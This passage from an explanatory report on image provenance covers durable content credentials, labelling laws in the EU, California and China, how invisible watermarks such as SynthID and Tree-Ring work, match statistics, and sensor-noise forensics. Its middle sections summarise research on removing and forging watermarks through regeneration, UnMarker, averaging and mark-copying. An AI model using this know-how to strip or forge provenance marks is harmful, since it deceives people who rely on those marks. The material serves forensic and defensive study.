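One response is to keep a second copy of the record where sharing the file cannot remove it. The US National Security Agency and its partners call this arrangement "Durable Content Credentials" and describe it as a signed record combined with a watermark and a system for matching fingerprints (NSA, 2025).

Suppose a news agency's software signs the manifest for the collision photograph as usual and also saves a copy in an online database, known as a manifest repository. The software hides an identifier for that copy in the pixels as a watermark, and stores a fingerprint of the picture with the manifest. The photograph then loses its embedded manifest on a social network. A checking program decodes the identifier from the pixels and uses it to retrieve the manifest from the repository. If the watermark is unreadable, the program can compute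 a fingerprint from the damaged copy and search the repository for the closest match.

Each step can fail. The watermark has to survive any changes made to the picture, and the checker needs the right decoder for that company's watermark and must know which repository to search. Somebody has to pay to keep the repository online, perhaps for decades if the picture becomes evidence. The World Privacy Forum reports unresolved questions about who would host and control the fingerprints and what the computation would cost. It also warns that repeated compression and changes of resolution can prevent a match. A looser matching threshold would recover more damaged copies, but it would also confuse pictures taken by two photographers standing side by side at the crash.

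Even a successful lookup gives weaker evidence than an intact record. The recovered manifest's hard binding cannot match the copy, whose bytes have changed. The lookup shows only that the copy contains a signed picture's identifier or closely resembles a signed picture. If a forger takes the agency's photograph from the social network and paints out one of the cars, the watermark may well survive in the rest of the image, and the lookup would then return a genuine record, signed by a camera, for a doctored picture. A forger could also try to copy the identifier onto a different image. An examiner therefore needs the original picture from the repository, or at least a thumbnail, to compare with the copy. The comparison of record and watermark that Nemecek and colleagues propose is just as necessary for a recovered record.

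Durable credentials also weaken the privacy that people gain by stripping metadata. WITNESS's filmmaker could delete the metadata before sending her footage, but a watermark would still lead to the stored manifest, and to her name if the manifest contained it. Repository operators can also see which files people are checking.

### Laws on marking and preservation

Governments have begun to require marks by law, starting with the companies that make AI generators. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output, and those who use AI to make deepfakes must visibly disclose it. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act that year, gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December. A code of practice gives companies a way to show how they comply and includes a standard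 set of EU icons. The Act exempts people who act in a purely personal capacity, which covers many of those who post AI pictures on social media.

Article 50 does not oblige social networks to preserve the marks. Their duties come from the earlier Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public security. The Act lists prominent labels on deceptive synthetic media as one measure a platform might take, but does not require them. Election guidelines from 2024 recommend that labels stay with content when people reshare it. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that most platforms do not put their labels into downloaded files, so the recommendation has had little effect so far outside the platforms.

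California's AI Transparency Act, which also took effect on 2 August 2026 after a 2025 amendment postponed it from January, goes further on preservation. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), the first duties fall on companies whose generative AI systems have more than one million monthly users. These companies must mark what their systems produce and, according to a California State Assembly analysis, offer a free tool that checks whether their own system made or altered a file. From 2027, the amendment also requires large online platforms to show users any provenance data they find and bars them from knowingly stripping it where keeping it is technically feasible. It adds duties for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

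The ban covers digital signatures and "system provenance data" that comply with widely adopted specifications. Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment* reproduces the definition of system provenance data, which is limited to data that cannot reasonably be linked to a particular user, such as the type of device or service that made the file. A platform could therefore delete the filmmaker's name and still have to keep the information that a camera recorded her footage. This partly answers the privacy argument for stripping everything, though the platform might also have to keep a signature made with a certificate in her name. State authorities enforce the Act and can seek substantial civil penalties. Private individuals cannot sue under it, even if they are harmed by a fake whose label a platform removed.

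China's labelling measures, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China in 2025 and in effect since that September, put the most detailed duties on platforms. Providers of AI generators must add visible labels in many cases and hidden ones in the file's metadata. A platform must look for the hidden label and tell viewers when it finds one. If it finds none but the uploader declares that AI made the content, the platform describes it as possibly synthetic. If the uploader declares nothing but the platform detects other signs of AI, it describes the content as suspected. The measures also forbid people to remove, alter or forge labels maliciously. Under these rules, a missing label doesn't settle whether content is synthetic, but the "suspected" category depends on detection software that can wrongly flag genuine recordings.

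Early compliance in the West was patchy. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS looked for the public detectors that new EU and California rules require. In *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, Indicator reported finding them for six of thirteen companies and fooling all but one. Better compliance would help most with AI content that people share innocently, because someone who wants to deceive can run an open generator on a private computer and add no mark. If the laws work, a missing label will become better evidence that a picture did not come straight from a popular AI service, but it will remain poor evidence that a camera took it.

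## How does an invisible watermark work, and how certain is a match?

Unlike a signed record, a watermark usually stays with a picture when a platform saves a new copy, but reading it is less clear-cut than checking a signature. The signal is often damaged, so the decoder's designers must choose how closely it has to resemble the expected signal to count as a match.

Engineers can add the mark to a finished picture or build it into the process that generates the picture.

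### Marks added to a finished picture

Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Seal*, describe the Meta watermark that Nemecek and colleagues used in their experiment. It relies on two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a picture and a string of bits, called the message, and produces a faint pattern. Software then adds the pattern to the picture:

**marked picture = picture + strength × visibility map × pattern**

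The visibility map gives each pixel a high value where people are unlikely to notice a change, such as along an edge, and a low value in smooth areas such as sky. The signal therefore consists of tiny changes in pixel values across the picture, strongest where there is detail. The decoder reads the signal from a copy of the picture, without comparing it to the original, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each bit. Software rounds each number to 0 or 1.

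Engineers train the two networks together. In each round the encoder marks a picture, a program crops, brightens or compresses it, and the decoder tries to recover the message. Training then adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's errors. A third network tries to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, which pushes the encoder towards fainter marks. These goals conflict, because making a mark more durable tends to make it more visible. Souček and colleagues deal with this by training a strong, visible mark first and then gradually fading it.

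Google's SynthID-Image has the same basic design. Google's own paper describes an encoder that marks each image after the model generates it, although *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) classes the mark as built into generation. Gowal and colleagues chose this design because one encoder can mark the output of every Google model, including future ones, and one detector can read all the marks. However, every mark alters the picture slightly, and marking takes extra time after generation.

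### Marks built into the generator

Users who run the software themselves can easily skip a separate marking step. The open-source release of Stable Diffusion had such a step, and Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Stable Signature* that disabling a single line of code removed it. They propose changing the generator itself instead.

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. It starts from random noise in a compressed form, cleans this up step by step into a compressed picture, and passes the result to a decoder that turns it into pixels. Fernandez and colleagues first train an extractor, a network that reads 48 bits from any picture. They then retrain the decoder so that the extractor reads a chosen 48-bit signature from the model's pictures. This retraining takes about a minute on one graphics processor. The signal ends up in the pixels, mostly in textured areas,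 and the extractor reads it directly from them. A company can give each customer a copy of the model with a different signature, and so trace a picture to the customer whose copy made it.

Tree-Ring (2023) and Gaussian Shading (2024) put the signal in the noise from which the model generates a picture. Tree-Ring writes a pattern of rings into the noise's frequencies. Gaussian Shading uses scrambled message bits to choose the noise values, which still look random as a whole. The signal therefore affects the whole picture instead of being added to the finished pixels.

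To read such a mark, a checker runs the model backwards to estimate the picture's starting noise, then uses a secret key to look for the signal there. *WaveMark* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later method of this type, takes 50 backward steps with a blank text prompt. The checker needs the model or a close substitute, and far more computing than one pass through an extractor. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run several orders of magnitude more often than encoders, so the extra computing is a serious drawback for a company like Google.

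### How many bits have to match?

An extractor outputs 48 bits for any picture, marked or not. If the picture has no mark, each bit should agree with the signature about as often as a coin lands heads, so about 24 will agree by luck. The software counts the agreeing bits and declares a match if the count reaches a threshold, t. The probability that an unmarked picture gets that far is:

**P(match by chance) = [C(48, t) + C(48, t + 1) + … + C(48, 48)] ÷ 2⁴⁸**

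Here C(48, t) is the number of ways to choose t bits out of 48. For t = 38, the sum is about 8.7 billion out of 281 trillion equally likely results, or 3.1 in 100,000. For t = 41, it is about 88 million, or 3.1 in 10 million.

Raising the threshold also means missing more marked files. Suppose recompression has damaged the marked files, and the extractor now reads each bit correctly 90% of the time.

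| Bits that must agree | Chance that an unmarked file passes | False matches in a billion unmarked files | Damaged marked files found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 of 48 | 3.1 in 100,000 | About 31,000 | 99% |
| 41 of 48 | 3.1 in 10 million | About 310 | 90% |
| 44 of 48 | 7.6 in 10 billion | About 1 | 47% |

The last column assumes that bits fail independently. Real damage often hits many bits at once, which would change the percentages.

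The right threshold depends on how many files the operator checks. Suppose a platform scans a billion uploads, and 10,000 of them come from one small generator. With a threshold of 38 bits, the platform finds about 9,900 of these and wrongly flags 31,000 other files, so three matches in four are false. With a threshold of 41 bits, it finds about 9,000 and wrongly flags 310, so about 3% of matches are false. An examiner with a single suspicious file can rely on a match at the 38-bit threshold unless they had very strong reasons to expect no mark, because such a match is about 32,000 times more probable if the file has the mark than if it does not.

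Detectors that look for traces of AI generation instead of a watermark do far worse at this scale. Fernandez and colleagues cite one from 2022 that caught half of AI images while wrongly flagging about 1% of genuine ones, which would mean 10 million mistakes in a billion genuine uploads. Gowal and colleagues compared watermarks in the laboratory at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would still mean a million mistakes, so a service that scans a large platform needs a much lower rate.

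Tracing a picture to a customer requires an even higher threshold, because the software compares the picture with every customer's signature and each comparison adds a chance of a false match. With 1,000 customers the overall risk is roughly 1,000 times greater, so Fernandez and colleagues raise the threshold from 41 to 44 of the 48 bits to keep the risk below one in a million. The same calculation gives a threshold of 46 for 100,000 customers. The researchers estimate that they could trace 98% of untouched pictures at that scale, but only 40% after a crop, a brightness change and JPEG compression.

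Longer messages make chance matches much rarer. An unmarked picture matches at least 75% of a 48-bit message by chance about 3.6 times in 10,000. With Pixel Seal's 256 bits, the probability is below one in a quadrillion.

All these figures assume that the bits extracted from an unmarked image behave like fair coin flips. Fernandez and colleagues found that one of their extractor's bits came out as 1 on about 95% of unmarked images. They added a correction that brought the worst bit down to 68%, then tested ten random signatures against 1.4 million unmarked images. The rate of false matches was close to the formula's, and slightly lower at the strictest thresholds. But those 14 million comparisons should produce only about four chance matches at a threshold of 41 matching bits, so the test could not confirm the much smaller rates the formula gives for higher thresholds.

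Gowal and colleagues avoid the coin assumption. Their decoder gives each file a score, and they compare it with the scores of n pictures known to have no mark:

**p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)**

If the detector declares a match only when p is 0.001 or less, it will wrongly flag at most 0.1% of unmarked files, provided they resemble the n test pictures. The smallest possible p is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so the detector needs about a million test pictures to limit false matches to one in a million. A similar comparison with marked pictures gives a second test, and the detector can return no verdict when the two tests do not settle whether a file is marked.

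### SynthID's requirements and threat model

Google wants SynthID to preserve quality, to be detectable every time in an unedited file, and to survive everyday editing. Gowal and colleagues tested invisibility mainly with human viewers. Team members compared marked and unmarked versions side by side, and the goal was a design that let them tell the two apart little better than chance. Outside raters saw one version at a time and looked for flaws. Marking should also add only a single-digit percentage to image generation time.

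SynthID must also carry a payload, a hidden message that can distinguish one company's files from another's. The version Google offers to partners holds 136 bits in a 512 × 512 image. Google treats detecting the mark and reading the payload as separate tasks, and in a damaged file, recovering the whole payload is harder than detecting the mark. An examiner may therefore be able to tell that a SynthID user marked the file, but not which user.

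The threat model covers attackers who want to remove a mark, forge one, alter the payload, or steal the models or secret keys. Some attackers can only submit files and see the answers, while others have the models. An attacker who has the same picture with and without its mark has a big advantage. Google trains the system against stronger attacks than it expects. It also makes each mark depend on the picture's content, so a mark copied from one picture should not work on another. The goal of making attacks difficult applies mainly to outsiders, because someone who has the models is much harder to stop.

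Google's deployment has since made that goal harder to meet. When Gowal and colleagues wrote, only trusted testers could use the verification service. Partners that mark their own pictures may now have both the marked and unmarked versions, and a public detector lets an attacker check whether an attempted removal worked. Google can limit queries and update the decoder, but it cannot change marks already in circulation.

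### Deployment and access in 2026

OpenAI adopted SynthID on 19 May 2026 for images made with ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its interface for developers, and extended it to audio on 31 July. In May Google (2026) announced that Kakao, a South Korean internet company, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, were joining Nvidia as partners. By Google's count, SynthID had marked 20 billion items by November 2025 (Google, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*), more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026 (Tarre, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*, 2026) and 180 billion by October (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026).

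For more than a year only selected testers could use Google's SynthID Detector, although anyone could ask the Gemini app about a file. On 7 October 2026 Google opened the detector to everyone at synthid.com. It checks images, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as coming "soon". Until the detector covers Apple's marks, it may find nothing in the driver's collision photograph, even though Clean Up marked it. OpenAI says its own checker accepts images, audio files and PDFs. EBU Spotlight, a site from the European Broadcasting Union, notes that OpenAI's checker does not check video.

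Neither service gives the public its decoder. An examiner has to upload the file to the company, which may be unacceptable for confidential evidence, and cannot repeat the test on an isolated computer. This limits what an expert can say in court about the reading. Meta has published the code for Pixel Seal, so anybody can repeat a reading of that mark, but attackers can also study the code.

Some of Google's other tools give similar-looking answers based on different evidence. The Gemini app combines a watermark check with the AI model's reasoning about the picture. Google also sells businesses a Content Detection API that looks for unusual noise and other artifacts, according to InfoQ (2026), so it can flag images from generators that add no watermark. An examiner should record which tool gave a result.

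### What a match proves

A match is strong evidence that a particular provider's system marked this file or an earlier version of it, as long as nobody forged the mark. The driver's edited photograph shows that Simons (2026) goes too far in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* by writing that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. OpenAI describes its checker more carefully, referring to signals that its tools "processed" a file. A match does not establish how much of the picture the tool changed. It identifies the user only if the payload contains an identifier that the provider can link to an account.

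A missing watermark, like a missing record, is useful only for testing a specific claim about a file's history. It is good evidence that a file is not an untouched ChatGPT download from June 2026, but it is not evidence against a download from April, before OpenAI adopted SynthID. Gowal and colleagues also describe leaving some pictures unmarked, such as nearly uniform ones, where a mark is hard to hide.

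A watermark detector cannot distinguish camera photographs from images made by a generator that never marks its output, such as an open model run without a marking step. It returns "no match" for practically every image of either kind, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1, however low the detector's error rates are.

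## How well do watermarks survive laundering?

If a detector finds no watermark in a picture, either the picture never had one or something later destroyed it. To choose between these explanations, an examiner needs to know how often watermarks get destroyed. Researchers have measured this for many published watermarks, mostly in still images. They know much less about Google's SynthID, because the company keeps its decoder private.

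### Everyday handling

Engineers train most modern watermarks to withstand the changes that phones and websites make to pictures. Google DeepMind (2023) said of its own product, SynthID, at launch that the mark stays detectable after filters, colour changes and the kind of compression used for JPEGs. The company also says its audio watermark withstands added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed.

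Some outside evidence supports them. In July 2026 a fake image of the US senator Mitch McConnell spread across several platforms, partly as screenshots, and its SynthID mark was still readable, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. This case shows that the mark can survive but not how often it does, and fakes that have lost their marks rarely lead to news stories about watermarks.

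Informal tests of SynthID can also go wrong. Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID detector confuses results within same chat* (2026) reports that the Gemini app, when asked about several files in one chat, repeated its answer for the first file. Google told the fact-checking site on 16 July that it had fixed the fault. Before the fix, anyone who uploaded a marked picture and then a damaged copy in the same chat could have wrongly concluded that the mark had survived.

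*UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) tested its own removal method on seven published watermarks in the laboratory. The 2024 preprint also reports how the same marks held up under ordinary changes to the image. Stable Signature, which Fernandez and colleagues built into an image generator, survived every realistic change. So did Tree-Ring, which hides its pattern in the generator's starting noise, and StegaStamp, which adds an unusually strong pattern to a finished picture. HiDDeN, an early neural-network mark, failed under compression and blurring, and one older mark failed under cropping. *Hide&Seek* (2026) reports a similar ranking, with StegaStamp and Tree-Ring still detected every time in most of its tests.

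In *One Prompt Is Enough*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead measured the share of bits decoded wrongly. For RivaGAN, another neural-network watermark, that share was zero after blurring and about 0.1% after heavy cropping, but 30% after rotation. For DwtDct, which relies on older signal processing, it was 31% after blurring alone. Rotation matters less than the 30% suggests, because an examiner can see that a picture is tilted and straighten it before reading the watermark.

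### Regeneration

Regeneration damages watermarks much more. The generative model compresses a picture, adds random noise and rebuilds a clean picture from the result. It was trained on photographs, so it restores features such as faces and cars, but nothing in that training leads it to restore a watermark's faint pattern.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, tested regeneration on 500 photographs and 500 AI images with four watermarks. At a 1% false positive rate, the detectors found every mark before the attack. Regeneration removed three of the marks, including RivaGAN, more than 99% of the time. The regenerated copies stayed close to the originals, with a typical pixel error of around 3% of the brightness range or less. The fourth mark, StegaStamp, survived until the researchers added enough noise to damage the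 pictures noticeably.

*The Orthogonal Vulnerabilities of Generative AI Watermarks* (Yu and Wei, March 2026) compared RivaGAN, which sits in the pixels, with Tree-Ring. Yu and Wei damaged pictures at 30 strengths, using 100 pictures for each, and counted a watermark as defeated when its score fell below 0.2 but the picture's content was still recognisably the same. Regeneration defeated RivaGAN in 67% of tests and Tree-Ring in 18%, while cropping defeated RivaGAN in 23% and Tree-Ring in 43%. They conclude that the two kinds of watermark have opposite weaknesses and that future systems should combine them.

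The pattern fits the other studies, but the percentages are less reliable. Some crops removed up to 90% of the picture, which explains why Tree-Ring did much worse here than in the Waterloo tests. Yu and Wei also set no false positive rate, and they scored RivaGAN by the share of whole bytes recovered. A decoder that reads 28 of RivaGAN's 32 bits correctly, with one error in each byte, scores zero on that measure. But an unmarked picture would match 28 bits by chance only about once in 100,000 tries, so a proper detector would report a strong match.

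Commercial image editors can also regenerate pictures, and people use them without thinking about watermarks. Yang and colleagues gave three models from OpenAI and three from Google 100 photographs in three versions, each with a different watermark, and asked for faithful reconstructions. This produced 1,800 pictures. They report the share of bits that the decoder misread, where 50% is no better than guessing, but not detection rates. The table estimates detection rates for RivaGAN, assuming that bits fail independently and that a match needs 23 of 32 bits, the threshold Zhao and colleagues used for a 1% false positive rate.

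| Image model | DwtDct bits misread | RivaGAN bits misread | RivaGAN marks still found (estimate) | Typical pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, oldest of three | 49% | 46% | 3% | 20% |
| OpenAI, newest of three | 43% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| Google, oldest of three | 41% | 16% | 98% | 9% |
| Google, newest of three | 41% | 12% | Over 99% | 3% |

The estimates in the last two rows are probably too high, because the averages may hide big differences between pictures. If Google's newest model had removed the mark from a quarter of the pictures and left the rest untouched, the average would still be about 12%, but a detector would find only about 75% of the marks.

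OpenAI's models removed the most marks but also changed the pictures the most, often brightening or sharpening them. Both companies' newer models copied the picture more faithfully and on average preserved more of the marks. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, found instead that larger and more advanced models were better at removal. The two studies used different marks and mostly different models, so both may be right. A model that copies very faithfully will keep some faint signals that a powerful model will discard when it cleans up a picture.

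In Yang and colleagues' tests, requests that never mentioned hidden information damaged the DwtDct watermark about as much as requests that did. Someone who asks an AI tool to restore a blurry photograph may therefore destroy its watermark without knowing it had one.

The new file may also carry a different provenance record. Yang and colleagues sampled 100 outputs from each company and found traces of C2PA data in all of them, although they did not verify the signatures or test for SynthID. A genuine photograph could lose its photographer's watermark and gain a record naming an AI company.

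### The limit on detection after regeneration

Zhao and colleagues also proved that better detectors cannot fully solve this problem. Let D be the distance by which the mark shifts the picture, measured in the compressed form that the model uses, and let s be the scale of the noise that regeneration adds. Then, for any detector:

**true positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false positive rate) + D ÷ s)**

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. The paper states the theorem as a minimum rate of missed marks, which is equivalent. Its version of D is the size of the mark in pixels multiplied by a factor for how much the compressed form stretches or shrinks the mark.

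The limit follows from comparing a marked picture with an otherwise identical unmarked one. Adding noise turns each into a cloud of possible pictures, and the centres of the two clouds are D apart. The generative model receives one random point from one of the clouds and cannot recover what the noise erased. The detector's task is therefore no easier than deciding which of two overlapping bell curves produced a single number.

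At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Φ⁻¹ is about −3.09, which gives these ceilings:

| D ÷ s | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 2% |
| 2 | About 14% |
| 3 | About 46% |
| 5 | About 97% |

When D ÷ s is 1, failing to find the mark is almost no evidence that a picture was never marked, because at least 98% of marked pictures and 99.9% of unmarked ones would also fail the test. A match could still be up to 18 times as likely for a marked picture as for an unmarked one. Zhao and colleagues checked the theorem on 500 photographs carrying DwtDctSvd, a relative of DwtDct, with D ÷ s at about 0.86 or less. At a false positive rate of 1%, the theorem limits detection to about 7% of marked photographs, and the real detector found fewer than that.

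If the attacker adds too much noise, the model loses the picture as well as the mark. A second theorem, on image quality, shows that if the model can restore the unmarked picture from its noisy version, it can also produce something close to that picture from the noisy version of the marked one, with a somewhat higher chance of failure.

A mark can avoid the low ceilings by changing the image more. StegaStamp changes pixels about four times as much as RivaGAN, judging by the image quality figures that Zhao and colleagues report. If the compressed form preserves both marks equally well, an attacker needs about four times as much noise to reach the same ceiling. StegaStamp's larger changes also blur the image visibly.

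Marks in the starting noise, such as Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, avoid the limit in another way. Changing the starting noise changes the whole composition, so a marked picture has no nearly identical unmarked version, and D is very large. Zhao and colleagues found Tree-Ring resilient to their attack and recommend such marks as an alternative. They also concede that an engineer could design a mark that a particular model's compressed form exaggerates, but an attacker could then use another model.

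The theorem cannot be applied directly to commercial editors, since outsiders do not know what noise, if any, those models add. Yang and colleagues make the related argument that if a model's internal representation of a picture keeps almost no information about the mark, no decoder can recover the mark from the output. They could not test whether this happens inside OpenAI's or Google's models.

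SynthID adds a faint signal to a finished picture, so the limit applies to it in principle. Its ceiling depends on D, and estimating D requires marked and unmarked versions of the same pictures.

### Deliberate removal

By 2024, researchers broadly agreed that regeneration defeated faint pixel marks and that StegaStamp and Tree-Ring mostly resisted it. WAVES, a 2024 benchmark by An and colleagues, helped establish this. According to Kassis and Hengartner's summary, WAVES found that regeneration weakened Tree-Ring only when it considerably distorted the images. StegaStamp also withstood attacks in which researchers trained a substitute detector and learned to fool it.

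Kassis and Hengartner then designed an attack that uses no generative model and also works on the resistant marks. They argue that any mark that survives cropping and compression must alter how strongly the picture varies at different scales, from fine texture to broad shading. Their software disturbs those variations where people are unlikely to notice. It works without knowledge of the watermark or access to the detector.

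The preprint reports results for 100 images per mark, with detectors set at a false positive rate of 1%, or 2% for Tree-Ring. It measures visible change on a scale from 0 to 1 and treats 0.15 as the point above which people start to notice. The table shows five of the seven marks.

| Mark | Detected after regeneration | Visible change | Detected after UnMarker | Visible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
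| HiDDeN | 3% | 0.18 | 0% | 0.08 |
| PTW | 7% | 0.26 | 11% | 0.14 |
| Stable Signature | 0% | 0.32 | 4% | 0.05 |
| StegaStamp | 100% | 0.36 | 43% | 0.08 |
| Tree-Ring | 99% | 0.32 | 40% | 0.10 |

UnMarker damages the pictures far less than regeneration did in these tests, and it cuts detection of the two strongest marks by more than half. After the attack, a StegaStamp match is still at least 43 times as probable if the picture had the mark as if it did not, and for Tree-Ring the ratio is about 20. Kassis and Hengartner conclude that UnMarker leaves every mark "useless", and they mistakenly argue in their preprint that a detection rate below 50% is worse than a random guess. A detector that guessed at random with a false positive rate of 1% would flag only 1% of marked pictures. An examiner who gets a match on one file can still use it, though a platform that wants to catch most fakes would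 have good reason to give up on these marks, since it would miss more than half of the attacked ones.

Later work has repeated the main result. *Hide&Seek* found UnMarker slow but effective against both faint and strong marks, and presents attacks that need less computation and usually remove more. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) studies putting two kinds of mark in one picture. In its first experiments, UnMarker made HiDDeN nearly unreadable but left traces of StegaStamp.

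The evidence on SynthID is weaker. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* says UnMarker worked more than half the time on marks including SynthID, but gives no false positive rate or number of pictures. According to the United Nations University's *UnMarker the AI tool that exposes the fatal flaw in deepfake defense*, Kassis told The Register that detection of SynthID fell from 100% to around 21%. The drop is plausible given the results for other marks, but SynthID was not among the seven marks in the paper.

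If a system puts the same pattern in every picture, attackers can also isolate that pattern by averaging many marked pictures, which blurs away their contents. *Can Simple Averaging Defeat Modern Watermarks?*, a 2024 conference paper by Yang, Ci and colleagues, tested this on twelve marks. Tree-Ring detection at a false positive rate of 1% fell from 100% to 14% or less. Gaussian Shading also became unreadable, but only with visible damage to the pictures. Marks that adapt to each picture, including RivaGAN and Stable Signature, kept a decoding accuracy above 95%. Tree-Ring's pattern leaves faint ripples in the pixels of every picture, so a mark that escapes the regeneration limit can still be vulnerable to averaging.

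A software developer known as Aloshdenny claimed in April 2026 to have reverse-engineered SynthID in a similar way, using signal processing on about 200 Gemini images and no inside access. The developer said the work made it possible to strip the mark and to insert it into other pictures. Google denied this, according to Techyes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered*. SynthID's marks depend on the content of each image, which should defeat this kind of copying and so favours Google's denial, though the design is known only from Google's own account. If the claims are true, the ability to strip the mark would add little to what other attacks can already do. The ability to insert it would matter much more, because anyone could make a genuine photograph look AI-generated.

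An attacker can also write a second watermark over the first. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) reports that a small classifier can tell which scheme marked a picture from the picture alone, although designers want marked and unmarked pictures to look statistically alike. The attacker can then choose the new mark that does the most damage to the old one. A person might also damage a mark by accident when editing one company's picture with another company's tool. An examiner who finds one company's mark therefore should not rule out that another company's system handled the file earlier.

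Most of these studies assume that the attacker cannot consult the detector. Kassis and Hengartner justified this by pointing out that companies restricted access to their detectors, and noted that watermarks are vulnerable when the public can query the detector. Now that anyone can use Google's SynthID detector, these experiments may understate what a determined attacker can achieve.

### Forged marks

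An attacker can also add a valid watermark to a picture that its owner never made, for example to discredit a genuine photograph of a collision.

Some marks are easy to forge. Yang, Ci and colleagues used averaging both to remove Tree-Ring and to forge it. When they added the extracted pattern to clean pictures, the detector wrongly identified every one as marked. *WMCopier* (2025) trains a generative model on marked pictures so that it learns to reproduce the mark. With a large collection of marked pictures, which might cost about $800 to generate, it succeeded more than 90% of the time. It failed on Tree-Ring, which averaging could forge.

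A watermark can also make an altered picture seem authentic. *Breaking Semantic-Aware Watermarks via LLM-Guided Coherence-Preserving Semantic Injection* (2026) measured how often tampered pictures still passed as marked. Nearly all did with Gaussian Shading, Tree-Ring and a third mark in the starting noise. With SEAL, a mark tied to the picture's content, 7% and 0% passed under two earlier attacks, but 81% passed when the attacker used a language model to plan changes that fitted the scene.

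The possibility of forgery limits what a match can prove, however low the detector's error rate. For a genuine photograph that no AI tool has touched, a match can come from chance or from a forger:

**likelihood ratio of a match ≈ true positive rate ÷ (false positive rate + probability of a forged mark)**

If a detector finds 99% of marks, has a false positive rate of one in a million, and nobody forges marks, a detection is 990,000 times as likely in a photograph that was genuinely marked as in one that wasn't. If one disputed photograph in a thousand has a forged mark, that ratio falls to about 990. The probability of forgery depends on who had the file and what they stood to gain, so it can be far higher for a photograph in a bitter lawsuit than for a random picture on the internet.

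Several designs from 2026 try to bind a mark to the picture that contains it. *TetherMark* (2026) aims to stop people from moving a mark from one image to another. In *Reject and Report*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that a detector should also report attempted forgeries. If it only rejects a forged picture as unmarked, the owner never learns that someone is attacking the watermark or which picture the forger copied.

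Tripwire-WM works with generators that start from random noise. Each number in that noise has a sign, plus or minus, and a size. The best recent marks of this type use only the signs, so Tripwire-WM stores a coded summary of the picture's content in the sizes. The picture does not exist until the noise is complete, so the software first generates a draft from the same signs and summarises it. It then writes the summary into the sizes and generates the final picture. A checker recovers the noise from a suspicious file and compares the stored summary with what the file shows.

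A forger who copies the noise to another picture also copies the summary of the original picture. The checker then finds the owner's mark attached to the wrong content and returns "forged". It returns "watermarked" if the mark and the summary both match, "unwatermarked" if there is no mark, and "unverified" if the mark is present but the file is too damaged to test the summary.

Wang and colleagues tested the Tripwire-WM watermark against a forger who had the owner's image model and one marked picture. When the forger transferred the mark to an existing photograph, Tripwire-WM accepted none of the forgeries and flagged all of them, while an earlier design, SemBind, accepted up to 55%. When the forger generated a new scene from the copied noise, Tripwire-WM accepted at most 1.8% and SemBind up to 46.2%. Tripwire-WM still accepted at least 99% of genuine marked pictures at a false positive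 rate of one in a million.

Separate forgery-detection software did much worse. One detector caught less than a quarter of the newly generated forgeries, and it flagged at least 96.8% of genuine marked pictures as forgeries after they were blurred. Resizing or softening a genuine picture could therefore have led to an accusation of forgery.

These results do not carry over directly to SynthID or other marks that an encoder adds after generation, because Tripwire-WM needs control of the starting noise. The method also relies on keeping the summarising network secret, and Wang and colleagues assume that the forger cannot query the checker. A public detection tool like the one Google now offers would give the forger that access.

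## What traces can an examiner look for in a file with no label?

The collision photograph may reach an examiner with no provenance record or readable watermark, but it will still contain unintentional traces. Some support the claim that a camera recorded the scene ("genuine"), others point to a generative model ("synthetic"), and many show only that somebody edited or re-saved the file ("altered").

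### The sensor noise pattern

A camera sensor's noise pattern comes from small manufacturing flaws, which make each pixel slightly too sensitive or not sensitive enough. Kirchner, in a textbook chapter on camera identification, notes that the pattern looks random and covers so many pixels that two sensors are extremely unlikely to share one. The usual model of a picture is:

**I = I₀ + I₀·K + noise**

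I is the recorded picture, I₀ is what a perfect sensor would have recorded, and K is the sensor noise pattern, with one small number for each pixel. Where K is 0.01, the recorded pixel is 1% too bright. The noise term covers everything that changes from shot to shot.

To estimate K, an examiner takes a few dozen reference pictures with the suspect camera, ideally of something plain such as an overcast sky. Software smooths each picture and subtracts the smooth version from the original. This leaves a residual, W, which contains the pattern, random noise and a little leftover scene detail. The software then combines the residuals pixel by pixel:

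**estimated K = sum of (W × I) ÷ sum of (I²)**

The pattern grows with the amount of light, so bright pictures count for more. Random noise differs in every picture and largely cancels out.

To test a disputed picture, the software extracts its residual and measures how well this correlates with I × K, the pattern that the suspect camera should have left. It then shifts one against the other and measures again at every other alignment, where any agreement is accidental. The score is called the peak-to-correlation energy, or PCE:

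**PCE = (correlation at the best alignment)² ÷ average of (correlation at other alignments)²**

Examiners commonly declare a match above 60, which means that the peak correlation is nearly eight times its typical size elsewhere.

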